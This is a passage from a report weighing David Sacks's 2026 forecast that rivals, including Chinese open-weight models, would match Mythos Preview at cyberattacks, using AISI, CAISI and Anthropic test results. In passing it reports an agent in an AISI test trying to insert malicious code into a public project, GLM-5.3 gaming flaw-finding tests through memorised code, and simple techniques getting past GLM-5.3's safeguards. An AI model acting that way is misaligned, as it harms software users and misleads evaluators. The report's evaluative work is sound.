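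OpenAI says defenders used to struggle to find vulnerabilities and now struggle to patch all the ones they find. *Daybreak* cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. With a better model, people can send such a team more reports in a week than the team can check in a month. OpenAI therefore pays security researchers to filter the reports first.

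A head start therefore helps some defenders more than others. Apple, Microsoft and Google had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and they can send a browser or operating system update to their users within days. A head start of a few months could let them fix many vulnerabilities before attackers find them. It would help much less for a company with an old server that nobody has patched for years, because the company hasn't installed the fixes it already has available.

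## What did David Sacks say about the result, and has it held up?

David Sacks, an AI investor and adviser to President Trump, took AISI's result as evidence that Mythos Preview was the first of many models that could automate cyber tasks, not a "doomsday device". He expected every frontier model, including China's, to match Mythos Preview within about six months. That forecast was roughly right about China's best model, at least for building exploits. He also claimed that AI will make software safer, which is plausible but depends on how quickly people install patches.

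### Sacks's post and the politics around it

Sacks had been the White House's AI and crypto czar and now sat on the president's council of science advisers. Reposting AISI's announcement on X, he said GPT-5.5-Cyber had matched Mythos Preview. New Kerala's *AI Reshapes Cybersecurity Offense and Defense, Says US Advisor David Sacks* (2026) carried an agency report of the post on 1 May. But AISI's result was for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI didn't begin offering the Cyber variant until a week later.

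The Trump administration had conflicting policies towards Anthropic at the time. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, it was defending in court its attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon put its technology to "all lawful use", while other officials were trying to get Mythos Preview to more government agencies. The White House had also reportedly urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes the Commerce Department deciding who could use the model while fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge.

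Sacks's post was relevant to this dispute because, if many models would soon do what Mythos Preview did, there was less reason to treat it as a special case. In June, after the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, he argued openly against restricting access to American models. He wrote that the US would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

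### Was Mythos Preview only the first of many?

Other models did follow, and by late July CAISI no longer considered The Last Ones something only a few models could complete. Sacks's remark that Mythos Preview was "not magic" also fits AISI's first report on the model, which called it a step up "in a landscape where cyber performance was already rapidly improving".

However, Epoch AI calls Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one. Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

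Sacks didn't say what would count as a doomsday device, so that part of his claim is hard to test. No published test showed Mythos Preview taking over a well-defended network. No known disaster followed its announcement either, but this is weak evidence because so few organisations could use the model.

Anthropic agreed with Sacks that other models would follow, and restricted Mythos Preview for that reason. "The first of many" is a good argument against treating one model as unique, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, because more attackers can get the same capability if many companies offer it.

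### How soon did rivals catch up?

Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, which meant between October 2026 and October 2027, counting from its announcement on 7 April. Sacks was forecasting when all of Anthropic's rivals would have such a model, not just the first. His six months ran out at the end of October 2026, close to Anthropic's shortest estimate for the first rival.

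OpenAI was the first rival to catch up, and it did so much sooner than Anthropic expected. It matched the early version of Mythos Preview after 16 days, and matched the stronger version on The Last Ones after about three and a half months.

OpenAI had therefore largely met Sacks's forecast when he made it, and the harder part of the forecast concerned China. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released its V4 model, which it estimated was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If Chinese developers stayed that far behind, they would match Mythos Preview between early July and early October. However, DeepSeek was assessing its own model, and AISI's tests of V4 were less favourable.

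### Did Chinese models catch up?

In July, AISI compared two Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, with older closed models. The stronger was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) had released in June. On narrow cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

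DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. It matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the narrow tasks. But on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before V4-Pro and wasn't among the best models even then.

AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It regarded the range results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks. The range results also don't show whether a model stalled because it couldn't manage one particular step or because it couldn't sustain a long attack. CAISI independently judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6.

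These gaps could have misled a forecaster because AISI had compared the Chinese models with models from before the jump in April. As AISI itself noted, a four-month lag behind Opus 4.6 didn't mean anyone would match Mythos Preview four months after its announcement.

Two later Chinese models came closer:

| Model | Release in 2026 | The Last Ones | Building exploits for flaws in V8 |
|---|---|---|---|
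| GLM-5.2 | June | Average of 11 steps | Partial-credit score of 24% |
| Kimi K3 | July | Average of 17 steps, 1 of 10 completed | Partial-credit score of 32%, no full exploits for 41 flaws |
| GLM-5.3 | August | No reported result | 50 full exploits in 410 attempts |
| Mythos Preview | April (restricted) | Average of 22 steps, 3 of 10 completed (early version) | 56 full exploits in 410 attempts |

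Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones within three months of Sacks's post. That was well within his timeframe if "there" meant being able to finish such an attack at all. Kimi K3 finished once and the early Mythos Preview three times, a difference too small to rank the models, but Kimi K3 also completed five fewer steps on average. It was much weaker at building exploits. In the joint test by AISI and CAISI, which used Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run an attacker's code, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

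GLM-5.3 provides the best evidence for Sacks's forecast. Anthropic tested it on the same benchmark and it produced 50 full exploits, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That is a success rate of 12%, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Even if every attempt were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would range from GLM-5.3 leading by about three percentage points to Mythos Preview leading by about six. The real uncertainty is larger, because many of the attempts were at the same flaws.

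Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants to show that its caution was justified, so it has reasons to stress the danger of an open-weight rival. But a company would not normally exaggerate how closely a competitor's product matches its own, and the US government's testers also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

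Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show a similar pattern against Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was about as good at finding flaws, scoring 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark to Mythos 5's 83.8%, but much worse at exploiting them, with 130 successes on ExploitGym to Mythos 5's 247.

High scores for finding flaws may overstate a model's ability. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which Irregular inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on its memory of the original code. A model that remembers the original can spot the change without understanding why it is dangerous, but memory won't help it find a flaw that was always there.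 Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it may not distort comparisons between models much.

GLM-5.3 was further behind on long attacks. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while GPT-5.5 completed 7 of 11 before its release in April. If the two sets were equally hard, two equally capable models would show a gap that large by chance about 10% of the time. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* adds that GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment.

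By the end of October, one Chinese model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, and another had completed The Last Ones once. The evidence doesn't support Sacks's word "all", because the published tests cover only a few Chinese developers and DeepSeek V4-Pro was well short of Mythos Preview. American models had also improved, and the Straits Times reports a US government estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind them. China had therefore caught up with April's best model but not with the leading models of the autumn.

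### The models find bugs, but do they also create danger?

Sacks said that AI models discover vulnerabilities rather than create them. "The bugs are already in the code," he wrote, and using AI to find and patch them would "actually harden these systems," as Asianet Newsable reports.

Sacks is mostly right about where the flaws come from. Z.ai has published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities it found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Programmers had introduced those flaws, and an attacker might have found them without AI. There are exceptions, such as the agent in AISI's test that tried to add malicious code to a public project.

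But a flaw does little harm until someone can exploit it. A model that builds a working exploit has made something new, even if the bug is 20 years old. Patching code also doesn't remove every weakness attackers use, such as reused passwords.

The main problem for Sacks's argument is the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere. Publishing a fix tells attackers where the flaw was, and AI can help them use that information quickly. Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. Kumari reports that the model combined the two flaws into an exploit after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40.

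Suppose attackers used to need 14 days to build an exploit from a published flaw, and AI cuts this to one day. A company that installs patches after 30 days would be exposed for 29 days instead of 16. One that installs them after two days would be exposed for one day instead of none. The same model that helps the software's developer find the flaw can therefore leave slow customers worse off, at least until they patch faster.

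Some equipment may never get the patch. In SecureWorld's *Alert*, a security executive named Gallagher argues that cheap open-weight models will do the most damage to industrial systems and connected devices. Owners often don't know which old cameras, door controllers and heating systems they have, and rarely patch them. Gallagher's industry sells products for this problem, but the NCSC gives similar warnings about old systems.

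### Can defenders search first?

The best reply on Sacks's behalf is that defenders can look for flaws before attackers do. A developer can test a program before releasing it, when no customer is at risk. One fix can then protect everyone who uses the program, while an attacker has to break into each target separately. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. Finding a vulnerability doesn't fix it, but most of the repairs could not have begun without the search.

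How much a search helps depends on how complete it is. Imagine a program with 100 exploitable flaws, and an attacker with a 10% chance of finding any given one:

| Flaws that defenders fix first | Flaws left | Attacker's chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 50 | 99.5% |
| 90 | 10 | 65% |
| 99 | 1 | 10% |

Fixing half the flaws barely slows this attacker down, but fixing nearly all of them makes a big difference. Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find, and a defender with a similar model will tend to find the same ones as an attacker, so the search is more useful than it looks in the table. But developers keep adding code, and attackers will have better models next year, so defenders have to repeat the search. Each search helps only if the fixes reach users.

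Attackers can also find flaws that nobody has published. In another of Anthropic's tests, researchers working with GLM-5.3 found several unknown vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine. The model chained them into an attack that let a malicious web page read files on a visitor's computer. Fast patching doesn't protect against flaws the developer doesn't know about, so defenders have to look for such flaws before attackers find them or rely on other security measures.

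### Will attack and defence reach a new balance?

Sacks predicted a "big upgrade cycle", after which AI-powered attack and AI-powered defence would settle into an equilibrium. The upgrading seems to have started, given the vulnerabilities that companies have found and the NCSC's advice to replace old systems. But Sacks didn't say when the equilibrium would arrive or how to measure it, so almost any outcome could fit his prediction. An equilibrium could also be worse than the situation before AI, if the number of successful attacks per year levelled off at a higher rate.

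There was little sign of one by December, when OpenAI's newest models had just solved Zero Energy. As long as attack capability keeps rising this fast, defenders will have to keep preparing for stronger attacks.

Falling prices help both attackers and defenders. AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also the weakest, so the price of a successful attack fell by less than the price of an attempt. A hospital can use cheap models to check its systems more often, but it needs staff to fix what they find, while an attacker who will accept any victim can move on to the next one.

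The balance between attackers and defenders will probably vary by type of target. Browser makers may come out ahead of attackers because they can search for flaws constantly and update quickly, while a factory with 15-year-old controllers may not. Sacks's prediction is most convincing for actively maintained software.

### Did defenders get access before attackers?

Few people in the debate would dispute Sacks's view that it is important for defenders to get these models first. He thought GPT-5.5-Cyber might be the first cyber model that defenders "actually get to use" because it appeared not to be "token constrained", apparently meaning that OpenAI had the computing capacity to serve many users. Glasswing's members had already been using Mythos Preview for three weeks. For most other defenders his claim was reasonable, although OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to those who protect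 critical infrastructure. Axios reported that OpenAI was also helping federal agencies, state and local governments and allied countries sign up for its vetted-access programme.

Defenders with access to Mythos Preview led anyone waiting for an open-weight equivalent by nearly five months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The open weights also help defenders who were never invited to join Glasswing.

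Sacks's wish to put defenders first is in tension with his opposition to restrictions, because defenders can only be first if somebody keeps attackers from using the model for a while. He could answer that companies can do this through vetting, as OpenAI does, without the government deciding who gets a model. He could also argue that restrictions on American models achieve little once a Chinese one is available. In July, he called it "concerning" that Kimi K3 had come first in a ranking of AI coding ability, and Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes how he used the result to argue for light regulation.

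GLM-5.3 supports that argument only from the end of August. Before then, nobody could download a model that built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, so withholding American models could still give defenders more time.
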